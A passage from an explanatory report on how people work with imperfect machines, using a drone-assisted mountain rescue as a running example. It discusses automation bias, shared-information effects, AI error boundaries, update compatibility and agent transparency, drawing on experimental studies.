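Suppose the marker is 300 m along the path, and one searcher's own clue points to 600 m. Her best estimate of the walker's position is 450 m, and she expects the others' clues to average 450 m too. If the others each go halfway between their own clue and the marker, she expects them to be at around 375 m. With r at one half, she should go halfway between 450 and 375, which is 412.5 m. But the others can reason in the same way, so she should expect them to be closer to the marker as well. Repeating this reasoning leads her to 400 m, which gives the marker its weight of two thirds.

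The searcher hasn't made a mistake, because the marker helps her predict both the walker and the other searchers, while her own clue is less useful for predicting the others. In laboratory versions of the game, players also overweight public signals, though they often seem to reason only a few steps ahead, like a searcher who stops at 412.5 m.

The extra weight on the marker adds little to any one searcher's error. If an estimate from a single source has an expected squared error of 1, weighting the two sources equally gives 0.50, and putting two thirds of the weight on the marker gives 0.56. The effect on the party is larger, because averaging across searchers tends to cancel their private errors but not the marker's error, which they all share. The correlation between two searchers' errors rises from 0.5 to 0.8. By the earlier formula, even a very large party is then worth only 1.25 independent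 observers, down from 2. If the marker is 90 m out, the centre of the party will be about 60 m out instead of 45 m.

Morris and Shin's best-known conclusion was that more accurate public information can make a group worse off, because people shift towards it faster than its improvement justifies. Lars Svensson (2006), in a comment also called *Social Value of Public Information*, accepted the mathematics but showed how rarely this happens. A small improvement in the public signal does harm only if:

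α/β < (2r − 1)(1 − r)

The right-hand side is at most ⅛, when r is ¾. So improving the marker slightly can hurt only if its error variance is more than eight times that of a private clue. If r is one half or less, improving the marker always helps. When the marker and the clues are equally precise, the group is better off with the marker than without it. In the example, the marker cuts the expected squared error from 1 to 0.56.

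In a reply with the same title, Morris, Shin and Tong acknowledged that Svensson had opened a debate about how much the effect matters in practice. They also described a case in which public and private signals share some errors, as they would if the searchers had looked at the map before interpreting a footprint. Svensson answered that publishing the information would still help in a sensible version of that case.

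Svensson seems right that a better map is usually worth having. The model even understates the value of a shared map to rescuers, because it includes only how close people get to the truth and leaves out the benefit of coordinating. Two rescuers who need each other's help to lift a walker off a ledge gain a lot by going to the same place.

However, the model assumes that everyone knows how precise the marker is, and a plain marker doesn't show that. Suppose the searchers believe the marker is as good as their own clues, but thick trees have made its error variance 16 times that of the clues. With two thirds of the weight on the marker, their expected squared error is 7.2, compared with 1 if they had ignored the map. Improving the detector would help them, and so would telling them that it works badly under trees.

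## Why teammates often miss an error in the picture, and what helps them catch it

The rescuers on the hillside can check the map against what they see and hear. One of them may be close enough to see that a marker is really a tree stump, or to hear a call from a walker the drone has missed. Yet people often rely on the machine even when they have good evidence of their own. This tendency to follow a machine's output, or its lack of output, instead of checking other evidence is called automation bias.

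Trusting the picture without checking it causes two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a false report, as when a rescuer climbs to a marker without first looking through binoculars, which would have shown that it marked a stump. An omission error is failing to act because no report came, as when a rescuer walks past an abandoned rucksack because the map shows nothing nearby.

### What an imperfect aid does to one person

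*Automation*, Linda Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students who each worked alone at a simple flight simulator. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered a red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Out of 100 events, it failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and the map were always right.

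| | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events the aid handled properly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Events missed, of the 6 the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | – |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed about 40% of the six unannounced events. The events weren't hard to see, since students without the aid noticed nearly all of them.

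The aid still helped overall, because it increased correct responses by about 11 where it was right and reduced them by about 6 where it was wrong. If students had kept relying on it as much, it would have stopped being useful once it was wrong on about 20% of events, rather than the actual 12%. That calculation treats all events as equally important, which is unrealistic if the aid tends to fail in emergencies.

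On average, the students underestimated the aid, thinking it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. But those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. People who later report low trust in a machine haven't necessarily checked it.

Skitka also tested whether people look at the other evidence and reject it, or never look at it. She asked 70 students to imagine flying a plane with engine trouble. The computer recommended shutting down one engine, the gauges indicated the other, and the students read how reliable each source was. Across 18 versions of the problem, they showed no overall preference for the computer and mostly chose the more reliable source. She concludes that commission errors in the simulator happen because people don't check. This is plausible, although choosing between two engines on paper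 is much easier than choosing while flying the simulator.

### Adding a second person

If people miss errors because they don't look, a second person should help. Skitka tested this with 48 pairs of students and 48 students working alone, using the same simulator and a similar aid. Both students in each pair were responsible for watching the instruments. The pilot pressed all the buttons, while the co-pilot also did a page of multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties.

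Having a partner had no significant effect on the number of omission or commission errors. Across all participants, the average was 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, each out of six. The published version, *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000), concludes that teams and individuals were equally likely to make both kinds of error.

"Equally likely" is a little too strong, because Skitka reports only averages for pairs and individuals combined. If each student had missed 31% of the unannounced events independently, both members of a pair would have missed the same event about 10% of the time, or 0.6 events out of six. An experiment of this size would probably have detected a drop from 1.85 missed events to 0.6, but it could easily have overlooked a drop of half an event. So the students weren't checking independently, but a partner may have helped slightly.

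The co-pilot's job was also difficult. To prevent an error, the co-pilot had to look up from the sums, notice that the aid was wrong, and tell the pilot in time, and a gauge stayed in the red zone for only ten seconds. A co-pilot with nothing else to do might have caught more errors.

A companion study at NASA's Ames centre used pilots instead of students and found that two-person crews still made these errors. The study didn't test pilots working alone, so it can't show whether having a colleague helped.

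### Experts and wrong suggestions

Students in a simulator have little experience and nothing at stake, but radiologists, who have spent years learning to read images, also miss errors. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

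| Radiologist's experience | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| A lot | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion was right, the radiologists' experience made almost no difference to their accuracy. When it was wrong, the most experienced group was more than twice as accurate as the least experienced, but still gave the wrong rating more than half the time. A supervisor who compared radiologists only on cases where the AI was right could not tell which of them were able to catch its mistakes.

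The experiment compared right suggestions with wrong ones, but didn't compare either with giving no suggestion. If the images with wrong suggestions were harder to rate, that would explain some of the gap.

A more recent study avoids this problem by having the same people read the same images with and without AI. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a team led by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham asked ten readers to examine mammograms unaided, then again six weeks later with a commercial tool that marked suspicious areas. The final test set of 60 cases included 14 cancers that the tool missed and 14 normal cases where it marked something harmless.

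Readers were badly misled when the tool failed to mark a cancer, but they could often dismiss its false marks. On the cancers the tool missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers found) fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it. On normal cases with false marks, they correctly cleared 39% with the tool, up from 21% without it.

Both changes might mean only that readers marked fewer areas the second time. Everyone read the images unaided first, so the study can't fully separate the tool's effect from that of the reading order. Eye-tracking offers some evidence that readers relaxed. With the tool, they made 0.44 fixations per second on the missed cancers, compared with 0.47 without it, and each fixation was slightly shorter. These differences are small next to a fall of 32 percentage points, so readers may also have judged what they saw differently.

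Chen's team recommends setting such tools to avoid misses, since readers can reject false marks. The same reasoning favours a low threshold for the drone's detector. However, readers took 34 seconds over cases with four or more marks, compared with 25 seconds over those with none, which limits how low the threshold should go.

The simulator students had more trouble with false instructions than with silence, while the mammography readers had more trouble with silence. This is probably because the simulator's aid gave an order, while the mammography tool marked an area for the reader to judge. A map marker is more like the mammography tool's mark, so if that is the reason, the blank parts of the rescuers' map are more dangerous than the marked parts.

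### What only one person knows

In the cases so far, everyone on the team could see the evidence that the machine was wrong. Sometimes only one member has the evidence, and the team makes an error because it never discusses it.

Suppose three rescuers meet to choose between searching a quarry and a wood. All three have seen two faint detections at the quarry on the map. Each also has one clue that points to the wood. One found a glove, another saw a fresh footprint, and the third heard a shout. If all the clues are equally good, each rescuer arrives favouring the quarry, because each knows of two clues for it and only one for the wood. Together, though, they have three clues for the wood and two for the quarry.

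Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile, and Garold Stasser and William Titus began the experiments on it in the 1980s. Part of the difficulty is simple probability. If each of n people mentions any given thing they know with probability p, the chance that something known to everyone comes up is:

P(mentioned) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of three people has a 30% chance of mentioning something they know (p = 0.3), each detection at the quarry has a 66% chance of coming up, because all three know about it. The glove has only a 30% chance, because only one person knows about it. All three clues pointing to the wood come up in fewer than 3% of such discussions. The rescuers also agree from the start, so they have little reason to keep talking.

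Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, ran a recent version with 138 groups of three, who used text chat to choose the best of three candidates for a university post. Each member saw six ratings of every candidate, four shared with the whole group and two that only that member saw, so the group held ten ratings per candidate. The best candidate had the most top ratings among all ten, but the ratings each member saw favored another candidate.

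In only 32.6% of the groups that had no help from a language model did all three members choose the right candidate. These groups mentioned an average of 1.7 of the six private ratings for that candidate. The members had no reason to hide anything, because they earned a bonus only if all of them chose correctly.

A shared map can make this problem worse. Everything the drone detects becomes common knowledge as soon as it appears on the tablets, and it stays in view during the discussion, while the footprint stays in one person's memory. The map therefore gives the team more to discuss about the quarry but not about the wood. The remedy is to let people add markers for their own finds, such as the glove, the footprint and the shout. This is an inference, since Córdova and colleagues' groups had no shared display, but a rescue team could easily test it in an exercise.

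Machines that talk can also influence what a team discusses. *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2024) reports two randomised experiments. In one, people answered customer complaints with a version of ChatGPT that wrote either warmly or formally, then discussed the work with a human interviewer. In the other, teams of three or four solved a problem with a voice assistant. People kept using the AI's words with each other, more than the shared task could explain, and the assistant affected what teams paid attention to. This happened even with assistants that were not very capable, and among people who said they didn't trust them.

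Borrowing a machine's words isn't a mistake in itself, but it could make an error harder to catch. If the software labels a tarpaulin over a pile of logs "tent", the rescuers may start saying "the tent" on the radio, and anyone listening will assume that somebody has looked at it. Riedl and colleagues measured language, attention, mental models and cohesion, which don't tell us how many errors a team would miss.

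### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

One remedy is for people to record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Of the 14 cancers that the tool missed in the mammography study, readers found about ten without the tool and five or six with it. If they had recorded their own findings before seeing the tool's and kept to them, they might have caught roughly four or five more.

The readers would also have raised more false alarms without the tool. Of the 14 normal cases that the tool wrongly marked, they cleared about three without it and five or six with it. Both the gain and the increase in false alarms are upper limits, because nobody asked the readers to commit to a judgment before seeing the tool's output, and a reader who has committed may still back down on seeing that the tool found nothing. The test set also contained far more tool errors than an ordinary day's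 work would.

A way round the backing down is to have software combine the two judgements, as Steyvers and colleagues did with distorted images.

On the hillside, judging first means a rescuer has to search before she looks at the map, so she loses its main benefit, which is being able to go straight to a marked walker. She could save the method for decisions that are hard to undo. For example, before the team crosses the wood off its list, she could walk through it and report what she found, and only then open the drone's results for that area.

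### Giving one person a separate source

A more drastic version is to have one member work without the aid. That person might catch events that the aid misses. In the first simulator experiment, students without the aid missed 3% of the events it failed to announce, while students with it missed about 40%. But the students without it did worse on the 88 events that the aid handled properly, responding correctly to 82% of them, compared with 94% for students with it. One person with the aid and one without it might therefore catch each other's errors, provided that they talk. Skitka's study of pairs didn't test this, because both members could see the aid.

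People with the aid didn't look at the gauges often enough, even though the gauges were on the same screen and everyone knew they were always right. A separate source of information is more likely to help if watching it is somebody's main job.

The rescuers could do this by hiding the drone's detections on one tablet. The person using it should still see where the others are and which areas they have claimed, or the team will lose the coordination that the map provides. A dog or a heat-sensing camera would be a better second source than another person, who may miss the same half-hidden walkers as the drone.

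Only this person will know what they find, and groups tend to leave out information that only one member has. The team leader should therefore ask for the separate report by name before the team decides, or the person should put the findings on the map.

### Assigning someone to disagree

A team can also give one member, or a piece of software, the job of arguing against whatever the others favour. Córdova and colleagues included a language model that did this. The software checked each group's chat every ten seconds, and the model scored three possible messages for how helpful they would be: a summary of the discussion, encouragement for someone who had gone quiet, or a devil's advocate argument if the group was agreeing quickly without considering alternatives. The software sent a message only if the best score was above 70 out of 100. The model had only the chat as a source of information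 about the candidates.

In some groups everyone saw the messages, and in others each member had a private assistant. Both arrangements raised the share of correct groups from 32.6% to 56.5%. Groups with and without the model exchanged about the same number of messages, so the model doesn't seem to have made them talk for longer.

That is a large gain, but we can't say how much of it came from dissent, because nearly all the participants with a model received a summary and most also received a devil's advocate message.

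Another complication is that Córdova and colleagues counted a group as correct only if all three members chose the right candidate. Both private and shared assistants made groups much more likely to vote unanimously, so some of the improvement may come from members settling their differences rather than finding out more. The results for private assistants fit this explanation. Groups that had them were right just as often as groups with a shared one, but mentioned 1.9 private ratings of the best candidate, which is not significantly more than the 1.7 in groups with no help, while groups with a shared assistant mentioned 2.3.

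A tool that mainly produces agreement could harm a rescue team when everyone starts from the same wrong marker, so it matters what the dissenter argues against. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025), a study of how AI can support people's own reasoning, describes an earlier design in which a language model argues against either the AI's recommendation or the majority's opinion. If two of three rescuers distrust a marker, arguing against the majority would defend the map, while arguing against the AI would support the two rescuers.

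Dissent from software may also make it easier for people to disagree. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) reports interviews with junior members of groups that had a language-model devil's advocate. One felt less isolated and said, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". Another thought the extra effort wasn't worth it if the decision came out the same either way.

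A dissenter that objects to every decision can take up more time than it saves. In an invented example, the map is right in 95 of 100 decisions, and each objection takes three minutes to discuss. If the objections expose two of the five errors, the team has used 300 minutes to catch two mistakes, so each catch must save an average of at least 150 minutes to make up for the time. That may be worthwhile when a mistake would send people up the wrong side of a mountain, but not when the team is choosing a path back to camp. A dissenter that objects only to quick agreement on important decisions would take less time, and people would be less likely to start ignoring it.

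### Training people to check and to speak up

Skitka's experiment with pairs also compared three kinds of training. All the students learned that the aid could be wrong. One group heard that they could check its instructions against the gauges and the map, while a second group heard that they had to check them. The third group heard the same instruction as the second, and also learned what omission and commission errors are and how to prevent them.

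| Training | Wrong instructions followed, of 6 |
|---|---|
| "You can check" | 3.84 |
| "You must check" | 3.31 |
| "You must check", with an explanation of automation bias | 2.59 |

The explanation, a short talk, reduced commission errors by about a third compared with the ordinary training. The order to check had no clear effect by itself. Half of the students saw the word "Verify" added to every instruction from the aid, but this had no clear effect either. The word appeared whether the aid was right or wrong, so it didn't help them decide which instructions to doubt.

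None of this reduced omission errors. The "Verify" prompt couldn't have done much about them, because it appeared only when the aid announced something. The explanation of automation bias could have helped in principle, but acting on it takes more effort for omission errors. A student has to keep watching all the instruments while nothing seems to be happening, whereas avoiding a commission error only takes a glance at one gauge when an instruction arrives.

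Training can also encourage people to say what they have noticed. Shively, Lachter and colleagues describe crew resource management, which airlines developed after accidents in which the crew was at fault. It teaches crews to use everything available, including each other's opinions, and medicine has since adopted it. But it can only work on errors that somebody has seen, and its popularity doesn't show how many machine errors it catches.

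Skitka's results don't show whether the co-pilots saw the aid's errors and kept quiet, or missed them while doing their sums. Researchers could find out by asking each co-pilot, privately and straight after each flight, which of the aid's instructions had been wrong. If many of them knew, crews need practice in speaking up, but if few did, the co-pilot needs fewer sums or a screen without the aid.

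## Working with a machine whose perception people cannot inspect

A rescuer using a drone's map of a hillside can't search everywhere again on foot, so she has to decide which parts of the map to doubt. To do that, she needs to know how the drone perceives the ground, but the map shows only what the drone found. Machine perception is opaque when people cannot inspect its inputs, its coverage or its basis for classifying an object.

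### Four things a map can hide

| What the map hides | What the rescuer assumes | What is true |
|---|---|---|
| What the drone senses | It has a heat camera, so it will find a walker in a dark gully | It has only an ordinary camera |
| Where it is not looking | It sees everything below it | The camera points forwards, and a ridge blocks part of the slope |
| Which features drive its classification | It recognises people | It responds mostly to bright jackets and upright shapes |
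| How its errors are distributed | It misses the people she would find hard to see | It also misses people in plain view if they are curled up on snow |

She could know one of these without knowing the others. She could read in the manual that the drone has an ordinary camera and still not know which way it was pointing. Even with a perfect record of where it pointed, she wouldn't know that the software relies on bright jackets and so might mark a red rucksack and miss a walker in grey.

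In Geirhos and colleagues' tests, the errors of a standard image-recognition network were almost independent of people's. A rescuer searching with a drone may still assume that its detector fails where her own eyes would, because her eyesight is the only detector she knows well. Suppose the drone misses ten walkers, five in a wood and five curled up on open snow. If she searches again only in the wood, because that is where she would have missed people herself, she will find at most five of them.

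### Why predictable errors can matter more than accuracy

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy: The Role of Mental Models in Human-AI Team Performance*, call the division between the cases a machine gets right and those it gets wrong its error boundary. A user whose mental model of this boundary is wrong may trust the machine where it fails or overrule it where it is right.

Researchers used an online game set on an assembly line to test how people learn the boundary between the cases an AI gets right and those it gets wrong. An AI called Marvin judged whether each object was defective, and the player either accepted its answer or pressed a button to compute the right one. Accepting a correct answer earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and computing earned nothing. Players couldn't judge the objects themselves, so they could earn money only by learning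 when to trust Marvin.

Under these payoffs, a less accurate version of Marvin can earn a player more if its errors are predictable. Suppose a quarter of the objects are small circles, and one version is wrong about all of them and right about everything else, making it 75% accurate. A player who knows this pattern computes the answers for the small circles, accepts the rest, and earns 75 × $0.04 = $3.00 per hundred objects. Another version is 90% accurate, but its errors follow no pattern. The best a player can do is accept everything, which earns 90 × $0.04 − 10 × $0.16 = $2.00. The second version would have to be 95% accurate to earn the player as much as the first.

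The calculation assumes that the player already knows the pattern, but learning it can take several mistakes, and on the hillside each one could mean a missed walker. One player faced a Marvin that was wrong about small circles. The player learned to overrule it on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and later made another mistake on a red one before realising that colour didn't matter. Each wrong acceptance cancelled the earnings from four right ones.

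Bansal and colleagues recruited 25 people for each version of the game. Players scored higher when one combination of features, such as "red and square", described all of Marvin's errors than when it took two combinations. They also learned a boundary much more easily if Marvin was never wrong outside it. When Marvin was wrong about 85% of the objects inside the boundary and 15% of those outside, the share of players choosing the best action stayed close to half.

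The payoffs may partly explain that last result. With a 15% error rate, accepting an answer outside the boundary earned an average of 1 cent instead of 4, so players had less to gain from learning. The researchers also removed the lowest-scoring quarter of players to exclude people who weren't trying, which may have made the boundaries look easier to learn than they were.

A machine's errors can follow a regular pattern and still look random to people who can't see what the machine sees. Suppose a search drone's detector fails whenever the sun shines into the camera. If the rescuers' map doesn't show which way the camera is pointing, they will see the drone find one walker in a gully and miss the next for no apparent reason. Adding the camera's direction to the map would make these errors predictable without changing the detector.

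People who know a machine's weakness can also help it avoid failure. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a combat game in which researchers made an AI fail in particular situations, such as when an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Players who understood this could use their own units to draw the enemy elsewhere. Rescuers who knew that a drone had trouble facing the sun could fly it with the sun behind it.

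The paper suggests that a simpler, less capable AI may therefore make a better teammate than a complex one. *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022) likewise cites studies in which a less accurate AI may be the better collaborator. But direct evidence about which patterns of error people handle best is still limited. *Navigating AI Errors* (July 2026) notes that little earlier research had compared them.

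### When a better detector makes the team worse

Suppose 100 walkers are lost, 80 in the open and 20 under trees. The old detector finds everyone in the open and nobody under the trees. The rescuers have learned this, so they trust the map in the open and search the woods on foot, where they find everyone. Then an update makes the detector much better under trees but slightly worse in the open, and the rescuers keep working as before.

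| | Old detector | New detector |
|---|---|---|
| Walkers the detector finds in the open, of 80 | 80 | 72 |
| Walkers the detector finds under trees, of 20 | 0 | 18 |
| Walkers the detector finds in total | 80 | 90 |
| Walkers the whole team finds | 100 | 92 |

The detector now finds ten more walkers, but the team finds eight fewer. The detector has improved in the woods, where the rescuers were searching anyway, but it makes new errors in the open, where nobody is checking.

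*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) argues that updates should remain compatible with what users have come to expect. Bansal and colleagues measure compatibility as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. Here that share is 72 out of 80, or 90%. In an earlier experiment, they found that updating to a more accurate but incompatible model could reduce a team's performance.

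Developers can train a new version with an extra penalty for errors on cases the old version got right. In the example, a detector that still found all 80 walkers in the open and 5 of those under trees would be 85% accurate, which is lower than the new one, but the team would lose nobody. The penalty may prevent some improvements, though, and it matters less if users can relearn the boundary quickly and safely.

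Users can't adjust to a change in the machine if they don't know about it. Lou and colleagues see this risk in updates to AI agents. Telling rescuers only that "detection is now 90%" would make matters worse by encouraging them to rely on the map more. They need to know that the detector now misses people in the open.

### The three levels of transparency

Transparency is what a machine shows of its state, its reasons, its expectations and its uncertainty. The best-known way of organising it comes from the US Army Research Laboratory, where Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, adapted Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a review of work based on the model, describes what an agent should show at each level:

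- **State and plans:** what the agent is doing now and what it intends to do. The tablet shows that the drone is over the wood and will go to the quarry next.
- **Reasoning:** why it chose this plan and which constraints it considered. The drone is going to the quarry because that is the nearest unsearched ground it can reach on its battery.
- **Projection:** what it expects to happen, how likely the plan is to succeed and how uncertain the forecast is. The drone expects to finish the quarry in 12 minutes, but wind could force it back early.

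Endsley's levels build on each other, but these are independent, so a designer could show the forecast without the reasons. (The review extends the model to cover information flowing from people to the agent as well.)

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado et al., 2016) tested the model with people who directed a group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended a best plan and a second choice. Every participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. The agent was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as intelligence reports or the commander's intentions, so someone who always followed it would have been right 62.5% of the time.

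Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues used a similar task in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (2020). People defended a base with several kinds of unmanned vehicle, and the agent showed them a map of its proposed routes, either alone, with its reasoning, or with both its reasoning and the uncertainties in its plan. An earlier experiment by Helldin and colleagues (2014), which the 2018 review summarises, is closer to the rescuers' problem. People saw how accurate and how uncertain the sensors were while an automated classifier helped them identify targets.

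| Effect of more transparency | Performance | Response time | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helldin and colleagues | Better | Longer | Higher |
| Mercado and colleagues | Better | No longer | No higher |
| Stowers and colleagues | Better | Longer | Not significantly higher |

Performance improved in all three experiments, but the effect on response time differed. Stowers and colleagues think their participants took longer simply because they had to read the extra information. A few more seconds don't matter when rescuers are deciding whether to rule out a wood, but they might when a drone is about to turn back.

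Mercado and colleagues' design suits this kind of transparency particularly well. When an agent shows its reasons, a participant who knows the commander's intentions can see when the plan doesn't account for them. But a detector that has missed a walker has no plan to explain and no marker on which to show its uncertainty. The model is therefore more useful for checking a drone's decisions than for checking what it has failed to detect.

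### Showing people what the machine perceives

One project in the 2018 review built a display for a simulated robotic mule that carried supplies for a squad of soldiers. The display used icons to show what the robot perceived around it and its estimate of what its human teammates were doing, so a soldier could notice if that estimate was wrong.

Selkowitz and colleagues (2017) tested four versions of this display while participants also watched a virtual landscape for threats. The simplest showed the robot's perceptions, location, resources and goal. The second also showed the main reason for the robot's actions, the third added its predictions, and the fourth added its uncertainty.

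Participants understood the robot's reasons and anticipated its actions better when the display included predictions than when it gave only the main reason. The differences were modest, with an effect size (η²) of about 0.06. Participants' workload didn't increase with the predictions, and they trusted the robot most with this version. Showing the robot's uncertainty as well brought no further benefit.

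All four versions showed what the robot perceived, so the experiment didn't test whether showing this helps. Testing that would have required a version that hid the robot's perceptions and some cases in which the robot perceived something wrongly.

In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023) varied whether people could see the information behind an AI's suggestion. Their participants, recruited online, decided whether a probe should land on Mars. Some first saw the "world state", meaning the positions of navigation satellites, the dust storms near the landing site and the angle at which the probe would enter the atmosphere. Others saw this information and also had to answer questions about it, and a control group saw none of it. Everyone then examined six charts of the proposed landing, made a provisional decision,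 saw the AI's advice and made a final decision.

In the first experiment, with 90 people, the AI was always right. Before seeing its advice, participants with the world state had accuracies mostly in the range of 80–95%, compared with 60–85% for those without it. After seeing the advice, all the groups averaged about 90%. From this experiment alone, the extra information would seem to add effort without improving the final decisions much.

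In the second experiment, with another 90 people, the AI was right only 60% of the time. It failed in particular weather, and participants had to discover this pattern for themselves. When its advice was wrong, people with more information about the world state agreed with it significantly less often, but even the best-informed participants accepted about 40% of its wrong advice. They also reported more effort and mental demand than people who had only the charts.

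Srivastava and colleagues conclude that seeing the world state helped people learn where the AI failed. It may have, since the screen showed the weather that caused the failures. But the world state also helped people make their own decision about the landing, and someone with a better-informed opinion can reject bad advice without understanding why it is bad. The researchers could have separated these two effects by describing new weather conditions and asking participants to predict whether the AI would be right.

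Either explanation gives a rescue team a reason to show the drone's camera image beside each marker. A rescuer might see that a marker points to a tree stump, and after several stumps she might learn that the software confuses them with people. The images would not help with areas the camera never covered, and nobody has time to watch every frame in which the software found nothing.

### When an explanation doesn't help

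The software can also make its perception less opaque by explaining why it classified something as a person. For example, the tablet could outline the part of the image that most influenced the classification and add the words "upright, red". Bansal and colleagues note that it is unclear when such explanations improve teamwork. An explanation may describe how a system works without showing when it will fail, and checking the explanation can take as long as doing the task from scratch.

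An explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing. Suppose the software mistakenly marks a post with a red sign as a walker. The rescuer looks at the outlined patch, sees that it is upright and red, and feels that she has checked the marker. But she has only confirmed the features that caused the software's mistake. To find the mistake, she would have to look for something the software hadn't used, such as a face or movement.

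Acceptance is a poor measure of whether an explanation works, because greater acceptance is good only when the results are right. According to the 2018 review, Zhou and Chen (2015) found that showing people how a machine-learning system works made them better at monitoring it and more willing to accept its results. Researchers need to count how often people accept right and wrong answers separately, as Srivastava and colleagues did.

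The explanation may be unreliable too. Srivastava and colleagues point out that LIME and SHAP, two common methods for estimating which parts of an input influenced a model's output, can give very different results after a small change in the input. If the outline jumps from the jacket to the rock behind it between two nearly identical frames, the rescuer learns little about what the software relies on.

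Showing people more of the information a machine uses can lower the team's performance, even when all of it is accurate. In Bansal and colleagues' game, scores generally fell as the number of visible features increased, because each feature added possible explanations for the machine's errors. They note that this fits earlier findings by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues on how people reason about features. It would therefore be better to display the one condition that predicts failure, such as the sun shining into the camera, than to display twenty inputs and leave people to find the pattern.

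### Reading about an agent or practising with it

People can also learn about a machine before they need it. *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, the 2025 experiment with a target-finding game, compared two ways to do this. Sixty people, nearly all experienced video-game players, each flew a simulated surveillance aircraft while an agent flew another. Teams scored points by identifying targets and their weapons within four minutes. An aircraft had to enter a weapon's range to identify it, and the agent's aircraft could take more damage than the human's.

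Twenty participants read a six-page document about how the agent chose targets, what it did well and badly, and how it worked. Another 20 practised with the agent for one round. A control group practised without the agent and learned only how to give it commands. All three groups then played four rounds.

| Preparation | Average score per round | Standard deviation | Questions right about the agent, of 3 |
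|---|---|---|---|
| Document | 1,287 | 140 | 1.85 |
| Practice with the agent | 1,295 | 253 | 1.84 |
| Neither | 1,275 | 236 | 1.50 |

None of these differences was significant. The quiz was also very short. If every question had two possible answers, as the published example does, guessing would produce an average score of 1.5, the same as the control group's.

Both prepared groups were more likely than the control group to send the agent to identify weapons, which made sense because its aircraft was tougher. The difference was largest in the first two rounds, and the control group increasingly adopted the same strategy. So preparation saved some learning time but gave no clear advantage in points.

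The document led some people to play too safely. Many who read it left all the dangerous work to the agent. This strategy typically earned about 1,300 points, with 600 for identifying every target and 700 for finishing undamaged. The agent couldn't identify all the weapons alone in the time available, so these players gave up the bonus for finishing early. The best players took some risk themselves and earned both bonuses, although many who tried this lost more than they gained.

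People who had practised with the agent were more willing to let it choose its own priorities, because they had already seen what it did. In interviews, though, they showed less understanding of its internal processes than people who had read the document. They also reported more effort and frustration than the other groups.

Knowing the exact rules wasn't always useful. The agent favoured the quarter of the map with the most unknown targets, but only if it contained at least seven more than any other quarter. In a quiz, only 45% of those who had read the document correctly answered what the agent would do when the difference was six. Most participants thought the agent's formulas were too complicated to use while playing. They found it more helpful to know roughly how it chose targets and that it could survive more damage.

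Experience with other AI systems could be misleading. Among the prepared participants, those who had worked with AI or machine learning got an average of 1.45 questions right, compared with 2.11 for the rest. The researchers suspect that the experienced participants applied expectations that didn't fit this agent. The researchers recommend combining a document, structured practice and free experimentation, but didn't test the combination.

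The agent followed fixed rules, and the researchers didn't program it to confuse one kind of target with another. The experiment therefore shows how people learn an agent's decision rules. This is easier than learning where a detector fails, because a player can see the agent fly past a target, while a rescuer can't tell that a drone has missed someone she hasn't noticed either.

### What a display can show and what needs testing

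A display can show what the drone senses and where it has looked, because the drone's designers know which sensors it carries and its software can record where those sensors pointed. An icon for the camera type and shading based on Liu and Wu's coverage grid would correct the assumptions that the drone can see heat or sees everything below it. Adding them doesn't require understanding how the detector works.

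Displays are less dependable at showing which features led to a classification. An image beside each marker lets the rescuer judge the object for herself, but an explanation of the software's reasons may be unstable or falsely reassuring. To find out whether the detector depends on bright jackets, the team could photograph the same volunteers in bright and grey jackets and compare the detector's results.

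The software can't show its pattern of misses during a search, because it has no list of the walkers it failed to detect. Experience helps people learn that pattern only when somebody finds out that the machine was wrong. Players in Bansal and colleagues' game learned whether it was wrong after every object, but searchers on the hillside can't learn from a walker everyone missed until someone finds her.

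The team therefore needs tests in which it already knows where the people are. Volunteers could lie under trees, sit on snow and stand among rocks while the drone flies over. A few volunteers in each place would not be enough. If the detector misses 10% of people under trees and its errors are independent, it still has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of finding all five volunteers there. With 30 volunteers, the chance falls to about 4%.

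Once a team has such results, it can add them to the map. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes giving users "behavior descriptions", details of how an AI performs on particular groups of cases. A note on the wood saying "misses 6 in 10 people under thick trees" would be more useful to the rescuers than an overall accuracy figure.

After an update, the team could run the new detector on images saved from the old tests and list every volunteer the old version found but the new one misses. If most are on open snow, the rescuers know to start searching there on foot.

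## How teams learn how far to trust machine-provided information

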